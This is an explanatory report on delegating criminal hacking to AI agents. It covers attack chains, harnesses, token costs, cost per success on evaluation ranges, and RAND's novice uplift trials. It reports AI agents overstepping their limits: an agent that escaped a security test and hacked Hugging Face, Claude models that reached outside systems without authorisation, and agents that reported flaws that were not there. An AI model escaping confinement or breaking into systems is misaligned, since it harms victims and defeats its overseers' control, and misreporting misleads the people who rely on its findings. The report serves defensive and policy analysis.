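# Delegating hacking to AI: what it costs, who can do it, and what AI providers must do to prevent it

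## What does it mean to delegate hacking to an AI system?

Criminal hacking means getting into a computer system, or taking control of it, without the owner's permission. For most of the history of computing, people did this by hand, using software tools that each did one narrow job. Since about 2023 they have been able to delegate parts of it to general-purpose AI models, the same models that draft letters and repair office software. By late 2026 some attackers were delegating nearly all of it. Most people use these models through an AI provider, a company that offers them through an app or a paid programming interface. Others download a model and run it themselves.

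### An attack in outline

In an invented example, a dental supply wholesaler with about fifty staff keeps its customers' records in an online ordering system. A thief wants those records to sell or to use for extortion. The thief picks the company and learns what software it runs. The ordering system has a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its settings that lets someone do what the owner did not intend. The thief obtains an exploit, which is code or a procedure that uses the vulnerability, and sends it to the company's server. The exploit works, and the thief sets up a lasting way back in, controls the server remotely, copies the records and writes to the owner demanding money to keep them private.

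Security specialists call such a sequence an attack chain. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) uses a widely adopted version with seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponization (preparing the exploit), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and "actions on objectives" (in the wholesaler's case, the theft and the demand). A defender can stop the attack by blocking any one of these stages.

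Some stages of an attack are much harder than others. Rodriguez and colleagues assess each stage by the time and labour it takes, the knowledge it requires and how easily the attacker can repeat it against other targets. They call a stage a bottleneck if it presents serious hurdles. Finding a previously unknown vulnerability, for example, can take expert analysts months. The main danger they see is that AI could sharply reduce the time, money and skill needed for stages that used to be slow, expensive or out of reach for less sophisticated attackers. By the same reasoning, an AI system that only sped up the easy stages would matter much less.

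### Agents, harnesses and the bill

A chatbot answers questions and leaves the user to act on the answers. An agent is an AI model connected to tools so that it can carry out a task over many steps. Software called a harness gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering note from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes the harness as the loop that calls the model and routes its tool calls to the right place. For example, if the model outputs a request to open a file, the harness opens it and returns the contents. The model then generates the next step, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or somebody stops it.

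What an agent can do depends on both its model and its harness. A strong model may do badly at a long task if it has no structured memory and no way to recover from errors, and a weaker model can be more dependable in a better harness. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a report from the United Nations University, therefore recommends testing the two together.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and gives each a risk score from 0 to 100. One espionage operation scored 100. It used 30 attack techniques from a standard catalogue, but dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many, and several low-risk accounts used more. This operation differed because its operators had built software that let the model carry out one stage after another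 by itself. Anthropic devised the score, which involves judgement, but a plain count of techniques would not have singled out this operation.

Attackers also don't need to build a harness from scratch. In *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, Miessler (2026) counted 154 openly available harnesses made for offensive security work, 14 of which had appeared in reports of real attacks.

Providers usually charge developers by the token, a piece of text that is on average a little shorter than an English word. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written for one of the strongest public models of late 2026. An agent reads far more than it writes because the harness typically resends the record of earlier steps each time it calls the model. Descriptions of the available tools also count as input, according to Anthropic's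 developer documentation.

Suppose a job takes 100 steps, and at each step the model reads 20,000 tokens and writes 1,000. The 2 million tokens of input would cost $16 and the 100,000 tokens of output $4, for a total of $20. Anthropic charges only $0.20 per million tokens for text it has recently processed and stored, so the bill would fall to roughly $6 if nine-tenths of the input were repeated. The provider charges the same whether or not the job succeeds. This example illustrates the billing and is not an estimate of what an attack would cost, since Fable 5.2 has safeguards against that use. Researchers have measured the costs of attacks directly.

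### Three degrees of delegation

A person can delegate more or less of a hacking operation to an AI system. At the low end, the AI advises by explaining how a piece of software works, drafting a persuasive email or correcting a script, and the person carries out each stage. In the middle, the person assigns a stage to an AI agent, reviews the result and decides what to do next. At the high end, the AI runs most of the operation while a person picks the targets and reviews the results.

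The degrees of delegation are not sharply separated, and a single attacker may move between them in an afternoon. The degree of delegation also doesn't determine how much harm an attack does. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a breach of nine Mexican government agencies in which one capable operator used AI heavily but still directed every stage.

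The best public count of how attackers divide the work is *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a tracker that Miessler built from published reports. Its three categories roughly match the three degrees. Of 289 reported attacks since 2023, the AI assisted a human in 197, worked semi-autonomously in 67 and ran on its own in 25. The change over time is steep:

| Year | Reported attacks | Attacks in which AI did attack work itself |
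|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

These numbers cover only cases that somebody noticed and wrote up. Only 57 of the 289 cases were reported by two or more independent publishers, and a security firm has more reason to publish a case in which AI ran the attack than one in which it only corrected grammar. The direction is therefore easier to trust than the proportions. Guru and colleagues, who could examine the accounts directly, found that most users were still preparing for attacks. Of the banned accounts, 69% sought help developing attack tools, while 6.5% used the model to move between machines inside a victim's network.

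More capable models made the shift possible. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, reports in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* that eighteen months earlier the leading models routinely failed at tasks requiring basic skills. In early 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues gave one of Google's models 50 new security challenges. It solved 12, none from the hard group, and they concluded that it could neither carry out an attack from start to finish nor help much with a serious one.

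In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed the espionage operation that later scored 100. The attackers had automated 80–90% of the effort and left the critical decisions to people, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts. When that review appeared in February 2026, nobody had reported a real attack conducted by AI from end to end. Agents still issued irrelevant commands, lost track of where they were and got stuck on simple errors until a person stepped in. By September, Google's threat analysts had also seen no fully autonomous attack, but they had seen agents coordinate parts of attacks under human direction, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*.

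On 16 November 2026, Google reported that Russian-speaking hackers had built an AI system that went from finding flaws to breaking in with no person involved at any stage (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Some time after April, CSIS had called autonomous attacks "largely aspirational", a judgement that Google's finding has made out of date. Google's claim that this attack was the "first" is harder to reconcile with the 25 earlier or contemporary cases in the top category of Miessler's tracker. The tracker's criteria are probably less strict, since Google's description rules out human involvement even in the search for vulnerabilities. The attack was still a case of delegation, because people built the system and put it to work.

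### Who attacks, and what has held them back

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organisations with weak defences, says that before AI, nearly all attackers needed skilled people for most parts of an attack. This limit affected attackers differently.

States have money and training, and their intelligence services can work on one target for months. But they have too few skilled operators to collect all the intelligence they want, and they have to consider diplomatic consequences. CSIS judges that AI has so far refined abilities that Russia and China already had. Criminal groups want to make money. They can hire or train some skilled people, but each person can work on only so many victims, and each victim has to be worth the effort. CSIS cites the security company CrowdStrike's assessment that moderately resourced groups like these, along with North Korea's state hackers,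 stand to gain the most from AI. They know enough to check a model's output, but until now they have had too few people to work at speed and scale.

A lone criminal has to carry out every stage of an attack, so one missing skill can make it fail. Political activists, who attack to embarrass or disrupt an opponent, often work unpaid and without much specialist training, and many have ordinary jobs to lose. Novices have had, at most, a motive. CSIS doubts that AI helps people with little skill much, because they often cannot tell when its output is wrong. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* suggests otherwise. It reports that publicly available agents, with little guidance, solved a set of capture-the-flag tasks, which are exercises where the goal is to retrieve a hidden piece of text. An agent that runs its own code can detect when it fails and correct some of the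 errors a novice would miss, though a company's network is much messier than an exercise.

Of the limits on hacking, fear of being caught is the one where AI's effect is least clear. Investigators identify attackers partly by their habits in writing and programming, and CSIS warns that AI-written text and code may remove these clues. But when an attacker uses a provider's service, the provider can observe the operation while it is under way. Anthropic could study 832 malicious accounts because it had records of their requests. Automated attacks can also be easier to detect. Otto reports that the tools in Google's November case sacrificed stealth for speed and left conspicuous traces. A provider can't observe an attacker who runs a downloaded model, but that attacker may still leave such traces on the victim's machines.

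### Attacker scarcity

Irregular's *Offense at Scale* uses the term "attacker scarcity" for the protection that these limits offered everyone else. It is the assumption that few people can mount skilled attacks, so attackers leave most possible targets alone. In Irregular's example, a software company with 50 employees faces little risk of an expert, targeted intrusion because the people able to carry one out have more valuable targets, not because its defences are good. The dental wholesaler is in the same position, since a specialist who could break into its ordering system could spend the same weeks on a bank. Large companies have relied on scarcity too, by planning for a limited number of serious attempts.

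Irregular argues that this protection can weaken well before AI runs whole attacks. If a model makes the bottleneck stages quick and cheap, a person can direct everything else and still attack many more targets. Irregular therefore criticises tests that measure only whether a model can complete an intrusion unaided, since a model that fails may still change the economics of attacks. This fits the Mexican case, where AI extended one operator's reach even though the operator kept control throughout.

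Irregular earns its money from AI security, and its evidence comes from its own evaluations. It doesn't count the small firms that escaped attack because experts were busy elsewhere. Small firms were never safe from low-effort, indiscriminate crime. CSIS notes that 82% of the intrusions detected in 2025 used no malware, and that weaknesses in identity controls played a material part in almost 90% of the investigations by Palo Alto Networks, a large security company. Logging in with a stolen password doesn't take rare expertise. The scarcity of experts protected the wholesaler more narrowly, from skilled intruders who study its particular systems, and a capable agent could make such intrusions common.

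### Permission and intent

Companies also pay security testers to attack their systems. A tester looks for vulnerabilities, writes exploits to prove that they matter, and reports them so that the client can fix them. The tester may therefore ask an AI model for the same work a thief would, a problem known in the field as dual use. This is awkward for the provider because the two requests differ in whether the system's owner has consented, which the model usually cannot check. The provider would help thieves if it granted all such requests, but refusing them all would take a useful tool away from defenders.

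Guru and colleagues report that, on its most capable models, Anthropic blocks some activity outright, such as developing ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), and uses a verification programme for higher-risk work that defenders also do. The programme is a form of verified access, in which a provider unlocks sensitive capabilities only for users whose identity or purpose it has checked.

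In all the attacks described so far, a person wanted the break-in. Such misuse is the subject here, but AI agents have also broken into systems that nobody told them to attack. In July 2026, OpenAI said that one of its agents had escaped from a closed security test, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Cameron, 2026, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*). Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. In three of them, according to TechSpot, the models were working on capture-the-flag tasks and had been told they were in a simulation, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left them with access to the real internet.

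The two problems involve the same abilities and can do the same damage to a victim, but they need different remedies. A provider can reduce misuse by checking who its users are and monitoring what they ask for. Neither measure would have stopped the agent that attacked Hugging Face, because its user was OpenAI itself. Remedies for such attacks depend on how companies train agents, how securely they confine them during tests, and who is liable for the damage when confinement fails. California took the question of liability to court on 16 November 2026, when it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

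## What does an attack run by AI cost?

An attacker pays for failed attempts as well as successful ones, so the figure that matters is the cost per success, which is the average cost of an attempt divided by the share of attempts that succeed. For example, an agent that costs $2 a run and succeeds half the time costs $4 per success.

The formula works because an attacker making independent attempts needs 1/*p* of them on average to succeed once. A given attacker may succeed sooner or pay several times the average. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which an attacker can use to work out the budget that would make success nearly certain.

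Cost per success is a useful measure for an attacker who can try many targets, retry freely and profit from an occasional win. It is less useful for an attacker who must get into one particular system, because the first failed attempt may alert the defenders.

### Ten websites, nine break-ins

Small attacks can be very cheap. For *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, Irregular worked with the cloud security company Wiz to build ten websites, each with a flaw that resembled one from a real company, such as an airline, a bank or a domain registrar. Each website was a capture-the-flag task in which an agent had to retrieve a hidden text. The agents ran on three models available in mid to late 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), in a harness Irregular had built for such exercises. An experienced human tester solved the challenges first to make sure they were fair.

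All three models solved the same nine challenges. For six of them, the cost per success was under $1. The other three cost between $1 and $10 per success, because each run cost about $2 and only 30 to 60% of runs succeeded. At $2 a run, a success costs an average of $3.33 at the 60% rate and $6.67 at the 30% rate. At the 30% rate, an attacker who pays $10 for five runs has an 83% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7⁵). Getting above 95% takes nine runs, or $18.

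No model solved the tenth challenge in any run. The solution was in public records outside the target website, but the agents kept attacking the website itself. The cost calculation for the other challenges assumes that each new run has some chance of succeeding. If an agent consistently misses the solution, *p* is zero and there is no cost per success. More attempts then add to the attacker's bill without making success any more likely.

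The agents also had an advantage that real attackers often lack, because the hidden text proved that they had succeeded. Irregular found that without such proof, agents reported flaws that weren't there, exaggerated minor ones and had trouble telling useful access from noise.

When the researchers gave agents the whole domain that hosted the challenges, rather than a particular website to attack, each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much, though still between $1 and $10. The agents found several of the nine hidden texts, but not all. They jumped from site to site, tested for superficial flaws and seldom followed a promising lead for long.

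An agent did worse in one real investigation. Wiz's monitoring software had flagged suspicious activity on a customer's server, and the researchers asked the agent to find out how the intruder got in. It took about 500 actions over an hour and found nothing. A person then found in about five minutes that an administrative page was open to the internet and still accepted its default password, which had let the intruder in.

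That comparison was somewhat unfair to the agent. The researchers gave it a few pages from an earlier search to start from, and it never looked beyond them. The person had watched it fail and then searched much more widely. But an attacker faces the same difficulty, since nobody can give an agent the right starting point without some idea of where the flaw is.

### Fifty dollars against a hundred thousand

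Goldman (2026), covering the study in *AI has made hacking cheap. That changes everything for business*, reported that agents had done work for under $50 that would typically cost close to $100,000 if human researchers did it.

The first number is correct, because six successes at no more than $1 each and three at no more than $10 each cost at most $36 in total.

The second number is weaker. The closest match in the study is its list of bug bounties, the rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Eight of the ten challenges have a listed bounty, totaling $92,300, but $12,000 of that is for the challenge the agents failed. The bounties for the other seven, which the agents solved, total $80,300, against an AI cost of at most $34.

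Even the corrected total compares two different things, because a bounty is a reward for a result, and a company sets it partly according to how much damage the flaw could do. Bounties also have to make up for the time hunters spend searching systems where they find nothing. Unlike the agents, hunters don't know in advance that a flaw exists. One of the listed bounties, $5,000 for a folder left open to the internet, clearly didn't reflect the time needed to find it, since Irregular describes it as a quick find for an experienced tester.

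A fair comparison would use the hours the human tester spent on the same challenges, but the study doesn't report them. If the tester charged $125 an hour and took an hour on each of the nine challenges, the bill would be $1,125, about thirty times the most the agents could have cost. If each challenge took a full day, the ratio would be about 250. So the agents were probably much cheaper than a person on these challenges, but the study doesn't support the ratio of two thousand to one that the press comparison implies.

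### The price of taking over a network

Breaking into one website is only part of most attacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models on longer attacks using cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with a foothold inside the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over.

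*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on this range and a second range that simulates an industrial control system, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the oldest model, GPT-4o, completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps, and the newest, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the researchers saw no sign of the gains levelling off. The person running the agent needed more money for this, but no more skill. No model finished the attack, and the best single run completed 22 steps.

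A run of 100 million tokens with Opus 4.6 cost roughly $85 and completed an average of about 16 steps, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. No run took over the whole network, so a cost per success can't be calculated, as with the tenth website challenge.

In a separate analysis, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raises an agent's success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so each further gain costs more than the last. At a limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60.

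This pattern affects whether an attacker should pay for longer attempts or for more of them. Doubling the budget for an attempt lowers the cost per success only if it more than doubles the chance of success. If a $10 attempt works 20% of the time and a $20 attempt works 30% of the time, the cost per success rises from $50 to $67, so two $10 attempts are a better buy than one $20 attempt. If the same doubling raises the success rate from 5% to 15%, the cost per success falls from $200 to $133. A larger budget is most likely to be worth it on hard tasks, where a short attempt almost never works. An attack with 32 steps is such a task, since an agent that runs out of tokens at step 20 hasn't taken over the network.

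In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model later finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the industrial range, in 3 of 10 attempts.

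These results came from an easy environment. AISI planted vulnerabilities in The Last Ones, which has no security staff and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once the model had access, but said it couldn't be sure how the model would do against a well-defended one.

### Was a human expert still cheaper?

Soon after the April result, Bowley argued in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* that a person would still do the job faster, more reliably and for less money. (A pen tester, or penetration tester, is a security tester.) Bowley started from the best Opus 4.6 run, which cost about $80. Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token, and Bowley assumed that it would also need more tokens because the last steps of the attack are the hardest. Bowley therefore estimated $880 per attempt, or about $2,900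 to $3,500 per success, since three in ten attempts succeeded. A human expert working for 14 hours at UK rates of $125 to $190 an hour would cost $1,750 to roughly $2,650.

The method is sound, and Bowley was right to count the failures, but $880 per run is too high. At five times the price of Opus 4.6, $880 would pay for about 220 million tokens, and AISI stopped every run at 100 million. A full-length run would have cost about $400 to $425, assuming the same mix of tokens read and written. Dividing by the success rate of 0.3 gives $1,330 to $1,420 per success, which is less than the cost of Bowley's cheapest expert.

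The cost of using a human expert is also uncertain. Bowley's figure of 14 hours matches the estimate in AISI's paper, but in posts from April and July 2026 AISI estimated that an expert would need 20 hours for the same attack, without explaining the change. Twenty hours would cost $2,500 to $3,800. Neither estimate is based on a test, and neither is Bowley's assumption that the expert would succeed every time.

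Ten attempts are also too few to estimate the cost precisely. With 3 successes, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%, so the cost per success could have been anywhere from $600 to $6,000. The April data therefore suggested that the model was cheaper but didn't establish it.

Later results have settled the question for attacks of this kind. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports results on the institute's hardest range so far. Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its builders planted no route for an attacker to find. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

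*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The $50 and five hours reported in headlines were for GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run.

| Range and model | Full completions | Cost per attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | about $85 | no successes |
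| The Last Ones, Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 3 of 10 | $400–425 (estimate) | $1,330–1,420 |
| The Last Ones, Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 | $400–425 (estimate) | $670–710 |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | $429 (median) | about $429 |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 (median) | about $168 |

At Bowley's rates, $168 pays for between 53 and 81 minutes of an expert's time. A person would have to break into Zero Energy within that time to be cheaper than GPT-6.2 Astra. Small numbers matter less here than they did in April. Even if the model's true success rate were only 74%, about the lowest that fits 12 successes in 12 runs, the cost per success would be around $230. (A median also hides any unusually expensive runs, so the average may be somewhat higher.)

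AI and human experts are closer in speed than in cost. An expert who needs 14 hours would spread them over two working days, while GPT-6.2 Astra's median run finishes overnight. An attacker can also run ten agents at once, which is easier than hiring ten experts.

Some press coverage compared the five-hour run with the five months AISI spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it. It also lists the test's other limits. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking. A configuration mistake gave the agents more initial access than AISI had intended, roughly as if an attacker already had a foothold inside. The range had automated security controls but no security team to respond, and it was smaller than most company networks. A human expert would have had all of these advantages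 too, so these limits weaken any claim about real companies more than they weaken the comparison with a person.

The newer results don't contradict another of Bowley's points, that most successful attacks on companies still use deception, weak passwords and outdated software, and don't need a $168 agent.

### The expensive end

Some AI-run attacks cost far more than a few hundred dollars. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to resist quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. The attack effectively halves the strength of its keys. Finding it took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs, nearly six hundred times GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost for Zero Energy.

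HAWK was not in use anywhere, so the attack exposed nobody's data. The model was doing original mathematics on a design that specialists had already examined closely, which is different from finding a way through a company's network. The $100,000 is also the cost of one project that worked, and nobody can calculate a cost per success without knowing how many similar projects would fail. A lone criminal would struggle to justify that gamble, but $100,000 is a small sum for an intelligence service, and a weakness in a widely used scheme would let the service attack everyone who relied on that scheme.

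### The same ability for less

A newer model can lower the cost of an attack if its tokens cost less, if it needs fewer of them, or if it succeeds more often. The best evidence on prices comes from AISI's July 2026 comparison of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, with closed models that had reached the same level of ability a few months earlier.

The open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, got about as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier. A full-length run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and about $46 with GLM-5.2. On shorter tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that Opus 4.6 cost an average of $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12.

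The cost per task fell most steeply between Opus 4.5, at $12.50, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, at $0.28, a 45-fold drop in five months. This drop holds only for short tasks. A range run with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19, but the model got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already behind the best models when it came out. AISI also took these prices from the developers' own lists and ran the open-weight models through other companies, so its real costs may have differed. It counted only tasks that both models always solved, which excluded harder tasks where a cheap model might need many retries.

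Models have become more efficient as prices have fallen. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve of Zero Energy cost about 60% less than its predecessor's, and both models succeeded in every finished run. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that GPT-6 Astra's successful runs cost substantially less than GPT-5.6 Sol's even at the same price per token, because they used fewer tokens.

AISI has measured the same trend with a fixed budget. It measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time with 2.5 million tokens. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then went well beyond the trend, and solved the longest tasks in the set so reliably that AISI could no longer measure this length precisely for them.

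The newest abilities can be expensive even as those of six months earlier become cheap. Mythos Preview, for example, cost five times as much per token as Opus 4.6. But an attacker with an easy target only needs the older abilities. The comparisons cover less than a year and only a few pairs of models. They show costs falling by a factor of between 2 and 45 within months, but they don't support a single annual rate.

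### What the token bill leaves out

All the prices above cover only tokens. Irregular says its figures exclude the cost of developing an agent, adapting it to a target and paying a person to supervise it. A real attack would involve these costs and several others.

**The harness.** The price excludes the harness, the test software that Irregular and AISI had built before any of the runs. For criminals, ready-made harnesses have mostly removed this cost. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The agency attributes attackers' falling costs largely to ready-made harnesses, combined with cheap open models or access from illegal resellers. An attacker may still have to adapt the harness, since a general one can miss what a specialised one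 would find.

**Infrastructure.** An attacker needs servers, accounts that don't lead back to a real name, somewhere to keep stolen data and a way to collect money. The tests provided the equivalent for free. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own machines pays for hardware and electricity instead of tokens.

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its protections off, but Thesis9 reports that OpenAI released the model with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who want broader access. The $168 is therefore the cost of the computing, and a criminal can't simply buy the attack at that price. An attacker who can't get the strongest model to carry out the attack has to use a weaker model and accept more failures.

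**Failed targets.** Every target in the tests had at least one way in, but most real targets may not have one that the agent can find. This can change the cost per break-in more than any factor discussed so far. Suppose an agent costs $2 a run and succeeds 30% of the time against a vulnerable website, but only one website in twenty is vulnerable. The attacker doesn't know which one, and gives up on each after five failed runs. The 19 websites that aren't vulnerable cost $190 in total. The vulnerable one costs about $5.50 on average, because the attacker stops after a success, and the agent gets in within five runs 83% of the time. Dividing the total by 0.83 gives about $235 per break-in, compared with $6.67 if every website were vulnerable, as in the tests. If only one website in a hundred is vulnerable, a break-in costs nearly $1,200.

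These proportions are invented, and a cheap scan that rules out unlikely targets would lower the cost. But the example shows why Irregular warns that mass attacks need a different calculation from attacks on a single known weak point.

**Active defenders.** If a security team notices an agent, it can cut off the agent's access. This lowers the success rate and may also end the retries that make a 30% success rate affordable. If defenders stopped half of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, the cost per success would double. No test described here measures the effect of active defenders. The Last Ones had no defenders. Zero Energy had controls but nobody watching them, so, as Thesis9 notes, its result doesn't show whether the model could avoid detection or keep its access on a live network. However, AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", since a better harness or a bigger budget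 might get more out of the same models.

**Human time** is likely to be the largest expense in a cheap attack. One hour of an expert at $125 costs about as much as nineteen successes at $6.67 each. AISI used agents to look for weaknesses in its own systems. For less than £150 in tokens, one model found a way for an ordinary user to reach other users' data, and the whole project used less than £1,000. Asking models to analyse source code took little effort to set up but needed the most human time of any method, because AISI had to rely on its most experienced engineers to separate the important reports from the noise.

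An attacker may need less of that sorting than AISI did. Defenders want to find and rank every serious flaw, while a thief needs only one that works and can confirm it by copying the customer records. But somebody still has to choose the target, notice when the agent is stuck on a wrong idea and decide whether to keep paying. In Wiz's investigation, the agent spent an hour on a dead end, and a person who knew where else to look had to end the search.

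## How much skill does the user still need?

The person who supervises an AI-run attack can cost more than the AI, depending on how much that person has to know. An agent that needs expert supervision lets experts attack more victims but helps few other people, whereas one that a beginner can supervise creates many more possible attackers. Researchers study this by measuring uplift, which is how much more a person achieves with AI than without it. A trial that began in 2025 found little clear uplift, but by mid-2026 the same research group had concluded that beginners could now do much of what the trial's participants had failed to do.

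### A trial with the chatbots of 2025

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that the nonprofit research institute RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. In the trial, 157 people attempted a set of security challenges, including three complete attack chains. Half of them could use leading 2025 models as chatbots, such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half worked without AI.

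Assigning people at random to work with or without AI matters because those who choose to use it may already be better at hacking. At a 2026 hacking competition, 17 of the top 25 teams used AI agents, while most weaker teams did not, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*. In a simple comparison of those teams, skill that the players already had would look like a benefit of using AI.

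In RAND's trial, almost nobody finished the harder attack chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with a technical background. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. The differences in completion and speed were generally not statistically significant.

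So chance could explain the differences, but the trial didn't rule out an effect from AI. Suppose 80 of the participants were novices, 40 with AI and 40 without, and about half finished the easiest chain. Even if AI made no difference, the two groups' completion rates could easily differ by up to 22 percentage points. It would be hard to tell a real gain of 18 points from no gain in a trial of that size.

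Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because the AI gave beginners some basic skills, and perhaps the motivation to continue, but helped less with later work. *Script Kiddie Uplift* reports a similar effect. In 101 attempts at eight tasks, 38 novices used either AI-written code or only the internet. Those with the code got 0.88 of a step further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). This gain was statistically significant, but one more step rarely completes a long attack.

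Refusals also slowed people down in RAND's trial. Models refused requests from half of the participants who had AI, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-ups. Models that refused less often might therefore have helped more.

### The same challenges with an agent

In its follow-up, published in June 2026, RAND gave the same challenges to Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, using Sonnet and Opus 4.6, which were publicly available that April. The agent solved all of them. The researchers wrote prompts that contained no meaningful cybersecurity knowledge, and otherwise only had to step in when a process hung.

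| | Trial, September 2025 to January 2026 | Follow-up, April 2026 models |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the work | 157 people, half of them with chatbots | A coding agent |
| Time | Up to eight hours | Under an hour per challenge |
| Harder challenges | Almost nobody finished | The agent solved them all |
| Cost of model use | Not reported | Under $20 for the whole set |
| Comparison group | Yes | No |

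RAND concludes that anyone who can install a coding agent can now solve these challenges. It thinks it reasonable to assume that novices can exploit many systems that lack security updates, or will be able to very soon. Some people may still find the installation daunting, but a chatbot can help them. *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026) reports that widely available AI tools are already helping hackers breach corporate networks within hours.

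RAND's researchers, not novices, wrote the prompts in the follow-up. The prompts were simple, but the researchers knew the challenges and that each had a solution. They could also recognise a hung process, which a beginner might mistake for a slow one. It is plausible that unskilled people would get the same results, but the follow-up didn't test this. It also had no comparison group, so its results can't show how large the uplift was.

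One model used progress that a different model had already made on the same target. RAND treats this as a warning that agents could exploit systems whose owners haven't fully cleaned up after an earlier attack. It also means at least one run had a head start, so it took less time and money than it would have on a fresh system.

The most important limit is that the targets had known kinds of weakness and nobody was defending them. RAND says future tests need defenders who can detect and respond to an attack, and points out that AI may be helping defenders too.

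### Why the answer changed within months

With a chatbot, the user has to know what to ask, run the suggested commands, understand the output, notice when something has gone wrong and describe the problem well enough to get a useful reply. A beginner can fail at any of these steps and has to repeat them at every stage of an attack.

Small improvements at each stage don't help much when there are many stages. Suppose an attack has ten stages and a beginner has an 80% chance of getting through each one. The chance of finishing is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If a chatbot raises the chance at each stage to 85%, the chance of finishing is still only about 20%. At 98% per stage, it is about 82%. These numbers are invented, but they show how AI could help people noticeably with individual stages and still leave most of them unable to complete an attack.

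An agent runs and corrects its own commands, so it can raise the success rate at every stage without the user understanding the steps involved. The user's skill then stops being the bottleneck, at least for the technical work, and success depends more on how good the model and harness are and how many attempts the user can afford.

Between its studies, RAND switched to newer models and also began running them as an agent, but it didn't test the two changes separately. The switch to an agent probably mattered a great deal. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the models in the 2025 trial, each solved nine of Irregular's ten website challenges when they ran as agents, although those challenges differed from RAND's and may have been easier.

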